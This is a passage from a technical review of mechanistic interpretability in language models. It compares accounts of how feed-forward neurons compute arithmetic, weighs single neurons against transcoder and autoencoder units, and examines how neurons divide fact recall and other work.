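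All three accounts predict this stability, because a neuron that responds to digits or waves in the residual stream would also be unaffected by the wording. The 28 neurons of Feucht and colleagues work for months and hours as well as for plain sums. The test therefore supports a shared arithmetic mechanism but doesn't favour the rules account over the other two.

The distribution of families doesn't favour one account either. For symbolic addition in the 8B model, Naganna and colleagues list 808 matches to digit patterns in the result, 596 to its remainders and 387 to its ranges. The first figure exceeds the number of shared neurons (784), so it is probably a count of rules, not neurons. The large number of digit patterns may partly reflect periodic neurons. The algorithm has no remainder rule for division by 10 and treats "ends in 4" as a digit pattern, so a neuron of period 10 can add to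 that total.

### One mechanism at different stages

The accounts partly describe different things. A rule summarises the inputs that activate a neuron most, a period describes the whole curve of its response, and a digit is the part of the answer that changes when one swaps a group of neurons. All three descriptions fit the constructed layer for 8 + 6, whose parity neuron follows the rule "the result is even", has period 2 and affects only the units digit.

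Proponents of these accounts also treat them as partly compatible. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the explanation, since many heuristics rely on them. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that a rule neuron may approximate part of a digit calculation.

Rule neurons may build on periodic neurons in earlier layers. In the constructed example, the combined score from periods 5 and 2 is 2 for numbers ending in 4 and at most 1.31 for all others. A neuron in a later layer that activates only when this score is above 1.5 would follow the rule "ends in 4" exactly. The layers where the two kinds of neurons were found loosely fit this order. The periodic neurons of Feucht and colleagues are in layer 18, while most of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues show writing towards specific results are in layers 24 to 31. But these are a handful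 of examples, and the search for periodic neurons covered only one layer. Measuring how sharply neurons in every layer from 15 to 31 respond to the same sums would test the idea directly.

Researchers still disagree about whether the neurons are a "bag" of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues contrast a collection of heuristics with a robust algorithm, and mention that Llama-3-8B doesn't answer every prompt correctly. Errors don't settle the question, because a periodic calculation also fails when noise exceeds the right answer's lead over the others. When they compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower. The activations or write vectors were therefore somewhat off, which could happen under any of the accounts.

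Coordination between neurons is better evidence of an algorithm. The six period-5 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B jointly write a vector that rotates roughly in step with the sum. Independent rules could each favour the right answer without fitting together like this, so the neurons look more like part of an algorithm than a bag of independent rules, at least for this group and for small numbers.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

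To compare the three descriptions, researchers could record the activations of the neurons with the largest effects on addition, using half of all sums up to 999, including those with carries. They would fit three formulas to each neuron: its best-matching rule; a sum of separate functions of the units, tens and hundreds; and a sum of a few cosines. They would then run the model on the other half of the sums, replacing the real activations with each formula's predictions. The formulas would need similar numbers of adjustable parameters, since enough cosines can imitate any rule. If the cosines preserved the model's accuracy and the rules did not, the gradual parts of the neurons' responses would matter to the answer. If the separate digit functions did as well as the cosines, the units and tens would not need to interact within a neuron.

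Swapping only the period-20 neurons would test periods against digits more directly. Suppose the base sum is 24 and the source sum is 14. The two have the same units digit and the same position on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10, but they lie on opposite sides of the circle of period 20. On the digit account, these neurons could at most carry the tens digit, so the answer should either stay 24 or become 14. If each of the six periods contributes a cosine of equal weight, 24 would score 4 after the swap, while 14 and 34 would each score 5.12. If 34 became more likely after the swap, that would be evidence for periods, because its tens digit appears in neither sum.

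## Are neurons or learned directions the better units?

Rules, digits and periods all describe what a single neuron responds to. If a layer computes its results along directions that each combine many neurons, descriptions of single neurons won't fit well, and a search for neurons will find only scattered pieces of each pathway. Many researchers have assumed that language models work this way and have replaced the neurons with learned units before tracing any computation. In theory, a network could gain much by sharing neurons between functions, though probably less for the digits of a sum than for most other computations. But many of the learned units in later layers have turned out to be individual neurons.

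### Twenty-one results from seven neurons

A ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two on-off inputs. With read weights of 1 and a constant of −1, its activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, which is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. A layer could compute the AND of every pair of inputs with one neuron per pair, which takes 21 neurons for seven inputs.

Seven neurons are enough if no more than two inputs are ever on together. Each neuron reads four inputs, again with a constant of −1, in the combinations 1247, 1256, 1346, 1357, 2345, 2367 and 4567. Every pair of inputs appears in exactly two neurons, and those two neurons share no other input. A later layer can compute whether inputs 1 and 2 are both on by averaging neurons 1247 and 1256.

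| Inputs that are on | Neuron 1256 | Neuron 1247 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 4 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 1 for the right pair and at most 0.5 for any other pair, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. Each neuron responds to six different pairs, so no single neuron stands for "1 and 2". Each pair instead has a direction that combines two neurons. The last row shows that when a third input is on, the layer can detect a pair that isn't there.

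*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) develops this idea for large layers. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the $m$ inputs, and the AND of a pair is the average over all neurons connected to both. Averaging over more neurons reduces the errors, so a linear readout recovers every AND almost exactly. If few inputs are on at once, about $m^{2/3}$ neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are in superposition. For 1,000 inputs, that is on the order of 100 neurons, compared with 499,500 if each pair had its own neuron.

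This figure describes how the number of neurons grows and is a poor guide to the size of any real layer. The paper's abstract gives $m^{2/3}$, while one theorem in the body gives $\sqrt m$. The logarithmic factors can be enormous. In the simpler case where the inputs don't overlap, the proof uses a width proportional to $\log^8 m$, and for $m=1{,}000$ this factor alone is about five million. The proof therefore guarantees a saving only for much larger layers, although smaller ones may share neurons well in practice. Hänni and colleagues also don't prove that $m^{2/3}$ neurons are necessary.

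They also prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights allows the same readout. A classifier that can read a result from a layer's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that result. The evidence is stronger for the 320 neurons in Llama-3-8B from which classifiers read the digits of a sum, because interventions on those neurons also changed the model's answers.

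### A limit on sharing

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a limit on how much a network can share neurons among results. For a broad class of tasks, including lists of ANDs, a network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons to compute $m'$ results, so $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ results.

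The proof relies on the fact that each different task needs a different setting of the weights. Suppose a network must be able to put 1,000 on-off features into any order, with the weights determining which one. There are 1,000! orders, so the weights must hold at least 8,530 bits. At eight bits per weight, the network needs at least 1,067 weights, which fit in a square matrix connecting 33 neurons to 33 others. The argument holds for any activation function and any arrangement of the layers, and Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make some mistakes.

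The bound means that a layer cannot compute exponentially many sparse features, even though a space of $n$ dimensions has enough nearly orthogonal directions to represent that many. It also limits compression, because a network that is small enough must lose some of its results. But the bound still allows many results to share each neuron. One feed-forward layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 176 million weights, and at 16 bits each, the same counting argument allows roughly 100 million arbitrary results, or thousands per neuron.

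For all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 inputs, $\sqrt{m'}$ is about 707, which seems to contradict the figure of about 100 neurons, but the papers probably count different things. Adler and Shavit's lower bound includes the information needed to put the results in a prescribed order. Their weaker bound for unordered results falls to zero when the layer computes every possible pair, because there is then only one possible task. Hänni and colleagues don't count the readouts, which would need about 50 million more numbers to read 499,500 results from 100 neurons.

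Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their bound. When each input contributes to only a few results, they give every AND its own "output channel", a random set of neurons to which both of its inputs connect. The channels overlap, so each neuron belongs to many of them, and further steps remove the resulting noise. They report that later work found the same arrangement in small networks trained normally. Such a layer would fail a test for pathways that requires the groups to share few neurons, even though its results stay distinct.

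### Why digits gain less from sharing

Both constructions depend on sparse inputs. The seven-neuron layer fails when three inputs are on. Adler and Shavit's construction can handle $v$ active inputs, but the network then grows by a factor of order $v2^v\log m$. Adding 347 and 285 involves six digits, all active at once, and $v2^v$ is 384 for six active inputs, compared with 8 for two. These figures apply to one construction, and a better one might need a smaller network.

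Neither paper discusses arithmetic, but both suggest that a language model should share neurons between sums and unrelated text more than between the digits of one sum. Every sum needs all its digits at once, so a neuron shared by two digits would add noise to both in every sum. Sharing neurons between digits would also save few of them, because a layer with one neuron for every pair of digits at every position would need only 300 neurons for three-digit sums without carries, or 2% of a feed-forward layer in Llama-3.1-8B.

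This expectation is an inference with at least two weak points. First, neurons for particular digit values are each rarely active, so they could still serve several digits. Second, the theory covers only features that are on or off, a limitation Hänni and colleagues acknowledge. This matters here because a periodic neuron has a graded response to every sum.

### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders replace neurons

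If neurons serve many functions, it makes sense to look for better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector $x$ from inside the model and turns it into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

$$f=g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. A second matrix, the decoder, then rebuilds $x$ from $f$. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction that uses few active units, in the hope that each unit comes to stand for one concept. Two groups of researchers, Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al., applied this method to language models in 2023.

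An SAE breaks down a vector that the model has already computed, so it cannot show how a feed-forward layer got from its input to its output. Transcoders, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda introduced in 2024, fill this gap. A transcoder reads the layer's input and learns to predict the layer's output:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)\approx W_{\text{dec}}\,g(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

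A transcoder has the same form as an ungated feed-forward layer, but with far more units, few of which are active at a time. Each hidden unit has a read vector in the encoder and a write vector in the decoder. One public transcoder for Gemma 3 4B has 262,144 units in place of 10,240 neurons, and on average 47 are active per token. For the seven-neuron layer above, a transcoder with 21 units could give each pair of inputs its own unit.

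Transcoders also make it easier to trace a computation across layers. While a unit is active, its response changes linearly with its input, so researchers can calculate from the weights how strongly an earlier unit drives it. The cross-layer transcoder used to find the two addition routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku also lets each unit write to several later layers.

Arora and colleagues point out that the replacement has drawbacks. It never matches the layer exactly, which leaves an error that no unit explains. One concept can split into several units, or one unit can take over part of another's role. Researchers also have to train the units again for every model and every stage of training they want to study. These drawbacks are worth accepting only if the neurons themselves are poor units.

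### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Neurons looked worse than they are partly because earlier comparisons measured them in the wrong place. According to Arora and colleagues, those studies compared SAE units with the coordinates of a layer's output. The output has no preferred coordinates, so there was little reason to expect the ones they used to be meaningful.

Arora and colleagues tested both choices in Llama-3.1-8B on subject-verb agreement. The prompts came from four templates, ranging from "The parents" (followed by "are") to "The athlete that the managers like" (followed by "does"). For each template, they ranked the units by attribution on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-ranked ones and mean-ablated the rest. They then measured on 40 other pairs how strongly the model still preferred the right verb form. Neuron activations gave circuits about 100 times smaller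 than output coordinates did.

When integrated gradients was the attribution method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE units. With RelP, which needs only one backward pass, this difference disappeared. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is a tiny fraction of the candidates, because the count treats the same neuron at two token positions as two units. The SAE circuits also had an advantage, since they could include the unexplained error as a unit. Results for two Gemma 2 models were consistent with these.

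Small neuron circuits are unexpected under heavy superposition. Hänni and colleagues expect a network that shares its neurons as much as possible to have few concepts confined to a handful of them. But the agreement task has only one result, singular or plural, so it doesn't show whether separate results get separate neurons. The neurons in a small circuit can also be polysemantic. The 200 neurons that are nearly enough to choose the verb form may do other things in other sentences.

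### Transcoder units that are neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons and learned directions directly, using 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a transcoder unit a neuron feature if its encoder has a high cosine similarity with one of a neuron's two effective input directions and its decoder has a high cosine similarity with the same neuron's write vector. They mostly set the cut-off at 0.6 or 0.7. Random directions in Gemma 3 4B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, and in most of the transcoders the close matches formed a separate cluster, so the definition does not depend much on the exact cut-off.

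Two thirds of the way through each model, neuron features accounted for 38% to 83% of all unit activations, and for more than half in all but three transcoders. They were a much smaller share of the units. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, only 9% of the units were neuron features, but they produced 64% of the activations because they were active far more often than the other units. Counting distinct units therefore makes it look as if the transcoder found mostly new directions, even though most of the units active on a typical token are neuron features.

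A neuron's activation also predicts whether its matching neuron feature is active, with an AUROC of at least 0.977 for the typical feature. The features are more selective than the neurons, though, and in the layer examined most closely they were active only about a third as often.

The 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B reappear this way in three public transcoders. Most of the transcoder units that write to the addition subspace were neuron features of these neurons, and only those features had strong causal effects. Removing the features' contributions cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, close to the 24% that remains when the neurons are set to zero. A researcher who started from a transcoder would have found largely the same division by period.

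### Which units return when training is repeated?

A unit that reflects something in the model should reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders of several sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and looked for units whose encoder and decoder both had a close match in the other run. The percentages in this table are calculated from their counts.

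| Units in the transcoder | Units that recur | Neuron features that recur | Other units that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 94% | 9% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 89% | 3% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 91% | 1% |

Enlarging the transcoder from 256,000 to 1 million units added only 1,600 recurring units. This brought their total close to the number of neurons in the layer, which is 20,480 if each neuron's positive and negative sides are counted separately. But slightly more than half of the recurring units in the largest transcoder matched no single neuron.

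A unit's failure to recur across training runs counts against it less than recurrence counts in its favor. Two runs could decompose the same activations in different but equally useful ways, whereas the neuron directions are the same in every run. In some of the transcoders, many of the other units had also barely moved from their random starting directions. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at neuron directions instead, the share of units whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Reconstruction accuracy therefore can't show which set of units is better.

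The training method also matters more than is clear from the headline figures. Neuron features supplied 13% to 25% of the activations in the transcoders from the table and 64% in the public transcoder for the same layer, although the cut-off for the 64% figure was slightly looser.

Another test compares the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. In layer 22, the cosine between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Using only the transcoder's neuron features gave the same cosine with the layer's Jacobian, while using only its other units gave about 0.05. By this measure, the other units add almost nothing to an account of what the layer computes, but even the full transcoder is a rough approximation.

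In two small public cross-layer transcoders, the units that wrote most to later layers tended to resemble neurons least. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this result preliminary, but it is a reason for some caution about the two routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the comparison on Haiku's own neurons.

### Prediction match and reconstruction error

Shabalin and Piotrowski used the fraction of variance unexplained to measure how closely a replacement for a layer reproduces the layer's output. They used the KL divergence to measure how well the whole model still predicts text with the replacement. This divergence is zero when the replacement leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged.

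The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a layer's output has two independent coordinates. The first has a variance of 100 and no effect on later layers, while the second has a variance of 1 and determines the answer. A replacement that reproduces only the first coordinate leaves about 1% of the variance unexplained but loses the information that determines the answer, while one that reproduces only the second leaves about 99% unexplained but preserves the answer.

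In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons at each token did badly on both measures. The unexplained fraction was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map to correct the pruned layer's output. With this map, the neurons matched the original predictions better than transcoders did, but their reconstruction error was still substantially higher than the transcoders'. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same pattern in other models and conclude that part of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

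The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the linear map was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence and the paper mentions no such training for the transcoders. A fairer test would give both the same training.

The map also changes what the neurons write. If $M$ is the map and $w_i$ is a neuron's write vector, the corrected layer writes along $Mw_i$. The result therefore shows that the activations of a few dozen neurons contain most of what later layers need, but not that those neurons are enough with their own write vectors. This matters for claims about pathways, because two write vectors that are orthogonal in the model may not stay orthogonal after the correction.

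### Where learned units do better

Neuron features are rare in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, their share of activations rose from almost nothing in the first layers to more than half in the middle of the model, although the Qwen transcoders fit this pattern less well. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic and so less useful to copy. The evidence that models divide a sum among neurons comes mainly from the second half of the models, so the rarity of neuron features in early layers does little to weaken it. That rarity would matter for tracing how a model first recognises the numbers.

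Two-word phrases such as "public health" are the clearest case for learned units. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the unit in the first six layers that best distinguished the phrase from text containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the example that activated this unit most strongly contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 76% of the phrases when the units came from a transcoder, and for almost none when the units were neurons.

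The neurons still contained the information. A classifier that used one neuron per phrase had an average AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, and with eight neurons the average was at least 0.98. The phrases seem to lie along directions that combine several neurons, as the pairs do in the seven-neuron layer. However, a transcoder does not necessarily find such directions. In Qwen3 4B, one transcoder found them for 22% of the phrases, and another, trained by a simpler method, for 3%.

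On 113 broader classification tasks, in areas such as sentiment, language and code, the best single neuron matched or beat the best single transcoder unit on average in every model tested. Learned units therefore seem most useful for narrow and rare concepts, where the theory also predicts the most sharing.

Transcoder units also stay easier to interpret than neurons at weaker activations, where a neuron's responses become more mixed. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in layer 22, and none was specific to the colour. Some transcoder units in that layer combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. On the tokens where such a unit was active, a contributing neuron's activations formed a cluster separate from its unrelated uses. This is only one prompt, but it shows how a direction can separate a neuron's different functions.

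### Concepts built from groups of neurons

A transcoder starts with free directions, some of which end up on neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, start from the neurons and look for groups that are active together. They record the activations of a layer on many tokens in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and split it into two smaller matrices:

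$$A\approx ZY.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a group of neurons with positive or negative weights. The method keeps the groups small by setting all but the largest weights in each column to zero. $Y$ gives the strength of each group's contribution to each token. Its entries cannot be negative, so groups can only add to one another, although a neuron may have a positive weight in one group and a negative weight in another. Because the groups are made of neurons, multiplying a column of $Z$ by the down-projection gives the direction in which that group writes.

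Such groups can overlap. In GPT-2, the groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each group also had some neurons of its own. The groups for Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with those for the working days. Shafran and colleagues tested the core and each day's own neurons in GPT-2 Large by amplifying them after the words "I think that" and measuring the change in the score of each day's name. Amplifying the core raised all seven scores by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 points and lowered most of the others.

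Only differences between the days' scores affect which day the model ranks highest. The core changed these differences by at most 1.3 points, while each day's own neurons put that day 1.7 to 5.2 points ahead of the best of the other six. So the core neurons promote days of the week in general, and each day's own neurons raise that day above the others. Although the same core neurons take part in seven concepts, calling them polysemantic would be misleading because they contribute the same thing to each.

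The seven weekday groups can share a core of neurons without interfering because a model names only one weekday at a time. The ten possible values of the units digit are also alternatives, so the 50-neuron lists for changing single digits in Llama-3-8B could have a similar structure, with some neurons promoting a kind of answer and others selecting the value, but nobody has tested this. A sum needs both its units digit and its tens digit, so a core shared between them would blur the digits unless it supplied something both need.

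In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B, directions built from these groups changed the topic of generated text more successfully than SAE units did and detected concepts about as well. But Shafran and colleagues extracted at most 400 groups per layer, so it's unclear whether the method scales to thousands of concepts. The weekday experiment also amplified the neurons artificially, so the groups may affect the scores less in ordinary text.

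### What each unit is good for

Whole neurons seem the best starting point for finding out how a middle or late layer divides a calculation. They are the model's own parts, so they don't change with a random seed or the width of a transcoder, and swapping them tests the model itself rather than an imitation. It helps to treat each neuron's positive and negative sides as separate units and to concentrate on strong activations. The addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are the best example, since transcoders trained without reference to them led to the same conclusion.

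Learned units are more useful for early layers, for rare and specific concepts, and for working out what a polysemantic neuron does on a particular prompt. Factored groups suit concepts that several neurons produce together, especially families of related concepts with a common core. They may also help where a layer spreads a result over many neurons. The gated networks trained on modular addition spread their frequencies this way.

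The choice between neurons and learned directions arises only inside the feed-forward layer. Once the down-projection has added up the neurons' contributions, the residual stream holds directions, and the sum for 18 + 4 lies in a subspace regardless of which neurons wrote it. For this reason, the study of the 28 neurons used learned directions to locate the sum and neurons to explain how the layer produced it. The same combination could test a pathway proposed from transcoder units. A researcher could find the neurons whose write vectors match those units, swap their activations between two prompts in the original model, and check whether only the intended result changes. If the swap fails, the pathway may run along directions that no small set of neurons matches, or it may exist only in the transcoder.

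## Is the work divided the same way outside arithmetic?

Arithmetic may be a special case, because the digits of a sum follow exact rules and researchers know in advance which results to look for. Most text requires less orderly work, such as recalling a fact or choosing between plausible words. Neurons could divide this work by result, as they do for sums, with a group for each result the layer has to compute. They could also divide it by input type, with some neurons for rare words and others for common ones, or by function, with some strengthening what the residual stream already contains and others removing it.

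### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues traced both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with learned features. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 50 questions of this kind.

For each question, Arora and colleagues used the attribution method RelP to estimate how much every neuron contributed to the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens, and kept the neurons that supplied at least 0.5% of it. This measure also counts neurons that raise all five scores equally. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. They picked 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, were especially meaningful. These 23 fell into six groups, matching the categories Lindsey and colleagues had found.

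| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31 |

The labels fit the neurons only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron mentions only words ending in "un".

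Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed Llama's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' labels. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, Llama still named state capitals, but those of other states. In most of the 50 questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas.

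Austin is the right answer because it is both in Texas and a capital. These interventions changed one property and left the other alone, as expected if the pathways are separate. Swapping activations would better test whether the Texas neurons carry the identity of the state. If they do, inserting their activations from a question about Chicago, for example, should make Llama answer Springfield. The six groups also leave out 234 of the 257 neurons.

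The neurons therefore seem to divide this work by result, but they mostly compute the results one after another, whereas Llama has to work out all the digits of a sum together. The "Dallas" neurons are in layers 0 and 5, and the "say Austin" neurons are in layers 30 and 31. Layer 21 comes closest to computing several results at once, since it contains neurons from the "state", "Texas" and "say a capital" groups, but these neurons may be active at different token positions.

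### Looking up an athlete's sport

Nothing in the name Michael Jordan implies basketball, so a model has to memorise the connection. In 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried to work out how feed-forward layers look up such facts. It isolated layers 2 to 6 of a pretrained language model. Their input is a vector for an athlete's first name plus a vector for the surname, and their output represents one of three sports: American football, baseball or basketball. The layers gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of names.

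A linear layer could not do this, because it would compute each name's basketball score by adding one number for the first name to another for the surname. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, so both would need high scores. But the scores of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan would add up to the same total as theirs, so at least one of these names would also score high.

The team tested two hypotheses. The first was that individual neurons detect names by computing the AND of two tokens, such as "Michael" and "Jordan", and then write out all the facts the model has stored about that person. The second, which the team calls "hash and lookup", was that early layers scramble each name into a distinct code, and later layers use the codes to look up facts.

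| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recognise names | The five layers do not build on one another | Ablating the paths between layers hurt performance, especially paths from layer 2 |
| | The same neurons matter for every fact about a person | Neurons' effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated |
| | Neurons that write the sport compute the AND themselves | Typically only about 23% of the AND arose in the neuron itself |
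| Hash and lookup | The sport becomes readable abruptly, in the lookup layers | It became readable fairly smoothly, with a clear rise between layers 4 and 5 |
| | Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Their outputs were larger for known names |
| | Early layers break up the sum of first name and surname | Most layers' outputs were 60% to 70% of the way to breaking it completely |

The 23% comes from a measure of how much an AND contributes to a number. The measure is the number's average when both tokens are present, minus its averages when only the first or only the second is present, plus its average when neither is. It equals 1 for an AND, 0 for a linear function and −1 for an OR. Measuring this before and after each neuron's nonlinearity showed that earlier layers had already done most of the combining.

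The first hypothesis failed, and so did the strict form of the second. A weaker form survived, in which early layers scramble names but also pass on some information about the sport. The team describes this form as extremely hard to falsify and considers its attempt to reverse-engineer the layers mostly a failure.

The experiment on different facts is the most useful for the question of pathways, because the layers have to produce several results from one name at one token position. The team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model gave correctly. It then mean-ablated the neurons in the five layers one at a time and recorded how the log-probability of each correct answer changed. These changes were even moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, the year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and the year of his Olympics (1992), which suggests that the work is divided by result.

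However, a low correlation does not rule out shared neurons. Suppose that ablating four neurons changes the log-probability of one fact by 1, 1, −1 and −1, and that of another fact by 1, −1, 1 and −1. The correlation is zero, although all four neurons matter equally for both facts. The team also saw no relation in scatter plots of the real effects, but many neurons like these four could produce a plot with no visible pattern. Comparing which neurons have large effects, whether positive or negative, would measure overlap better. The experiment also covered only one athlete.

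The clearest part of the mechanism was a single neuron in layer 5 that responds to baseball players. Its activation separated them from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89. Mean-ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Zero ablation had a larger effect, raising the loss to 0.559 and lowering that probability to about 57%.

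The baseball neuron's read and write vectors have a cosine of 0.46, so it partly strengthens information about baseball that earlier layers have already written. But it does more than that, since its AUROC fell only to 0.83 when the team removed the directions for existing baseball information from what it reads. The neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the heading "External Links". A neuron can therefore contribute mostly to one result among athletes and still be polysemantic in ordinary text.

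### Six classes of gated neurons

Gerstner and Schütze also use their comparison of read and write vectors to sort gated neurons into six classes by function. They treat a cosine as nonzero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5.

| | Gate vector along the write vector, in either direction | Gate vector roughly at right angles to the write vector |
|---|---|---|
| **Up vector along the write vector** | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
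| **Up vector opposite to the write vector** | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| **Up vector roughly at right angles** | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the residual stream's existing component along its up vector when its gate is open. Suppose the up vector stands for the word "review" and the gate vector for the expectation that a verb comes next. If the gate value is 3 and the residual stream has a component of 2 along "review", the activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds more "review". If the component is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron makes "review" even less likely. A conditional depletion neuron does the reverse in both cases. A proportional change neuron has "review" as its gate vector, and its up vector determines whether it adds or subtracts "review", and how much.

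In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons belong to one of the five classes that write along something they read, and the rest are orthogonal output neurons. In layers 7 to 11, the five classes make up as much as half of the neurons, and more than 80% of the neurons in those classes are conditional enrichment neurons. Late layers have fewer neurons from the five classes, and these are often proportional change or depletion neurons. The other 11 models show the same broad pattern, though some also have many conditional depletion neurons in their middle-to-late layers.

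The boundaries between the classes are partly arbitrary. A cosine of 0.5 means only a quarter of the write vector's squared length lies along the read vector, so most of what a neuron writes may be new even if it is in an enrichment class. The orthogonal output neurons also don't form their own cluster. Many belong to clusters that lean towards enrichment or depletion without reaching the cut-off.

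A neuron's class also doesn't determine what it does on every prompt. A depletion neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B generally reduces "again" in the stream. But when "again" is already a plausible next word, the gate value is slightly negative, and SiLU turns it into a small negative number instead of zero. For example, with a gate value of −1 and an up value of 2, the activation is −0.54. The write vector points away from "again", so this negative activation adds some "again" to the stream.

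Neurons can be sorted by both function and result. The group for one result could include neurons that derive it, others that strengthen it and others that remove alternatives. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons add related concepts when a model recalls facts, and that depletion neurons remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. Their evidence comes from weights and a few individual neurons, and they leave the ablation experiments that could test this to future work.

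### Groups that work against each other

The contributions of neurons in one layer can also cancel. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, measured such cancellation in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The prompts link two names to attributes, and the model chooses between answers such as "red" and "blue". Shu changed the model's representation of how the attributes are related in a middle layer. The analysis then split the effect on the answer into contributions $t_i$ from different parts of the model and calculated

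$$R=\frac{\left(\sum_i t_i\right)^2}{\sum_i t_i^2}.$$

The ratio averages 1 if the signs are random. It is lower if the contributions cancel and higher if they reinforce each other.

The result depends on how we divide the model. Suppose two groups in a feed-forward layer contribute 3 and −2, and the rest of the model contributes 1, for a total effect of 2. If we treat the layer as one unit, it contributes 1, and $R$ is $2^2/(1^2+1^2)=2$, which looks like reinforcement. If we treat the two groups as separate units, $R$ is $2^2/(3^2+2^2+1^2)\approx0.29$, which shows strong cancellation.

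Shu found the same kind of change in the last feed-forward layer of both models. Shu used one set of names to select an eighth of the layer's neurons by their effect on the answer, then separated these neurons from the rest on 256 new pairs of names. In Qwen, $R$ was 0.03 lower for changes to the relation than for random changes before the split, and 0.11 lower after it. In Llama, the difference grew from 0.05 to 0.17. Splitting off random neurons of matched strength revealed less cancellation.

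If a group of neurons opposes the effect, weakening the group should make the effect larger. Shu reduced the selected neurons' response to the change by 10%, and the effect on the answer grew by only 0.00014 points of score in Qwen and 0.00006 in Llama. These increases are tiny partly because the intervention was small, and the controls matter more than the size. Weakening random groups of matched strength produced about five sixths of the increase in Qwen but less than a third in Llama. The selected neurons therefore stand out in Llama, while in Qwen opposition seems to be common among strongly responding neurons.

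This is a division by function, but a neuron's function depends on which answers are compared. If a neuron raises the score of "red" by 1, "blue" by 2 and "green" by 3, it supports "blue" against "red" and opposes "blue" against "green". Shu showed this for groups of neurons in a vision transformer. Weakening one group made a changed background affect the choice between two bird species more and the choice between two others less. A group selected using one pair of answers may therefore not have the same function for another pair. The paper does not report such a reversal for one group of neurons in the language models.

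### Neurons for rare words

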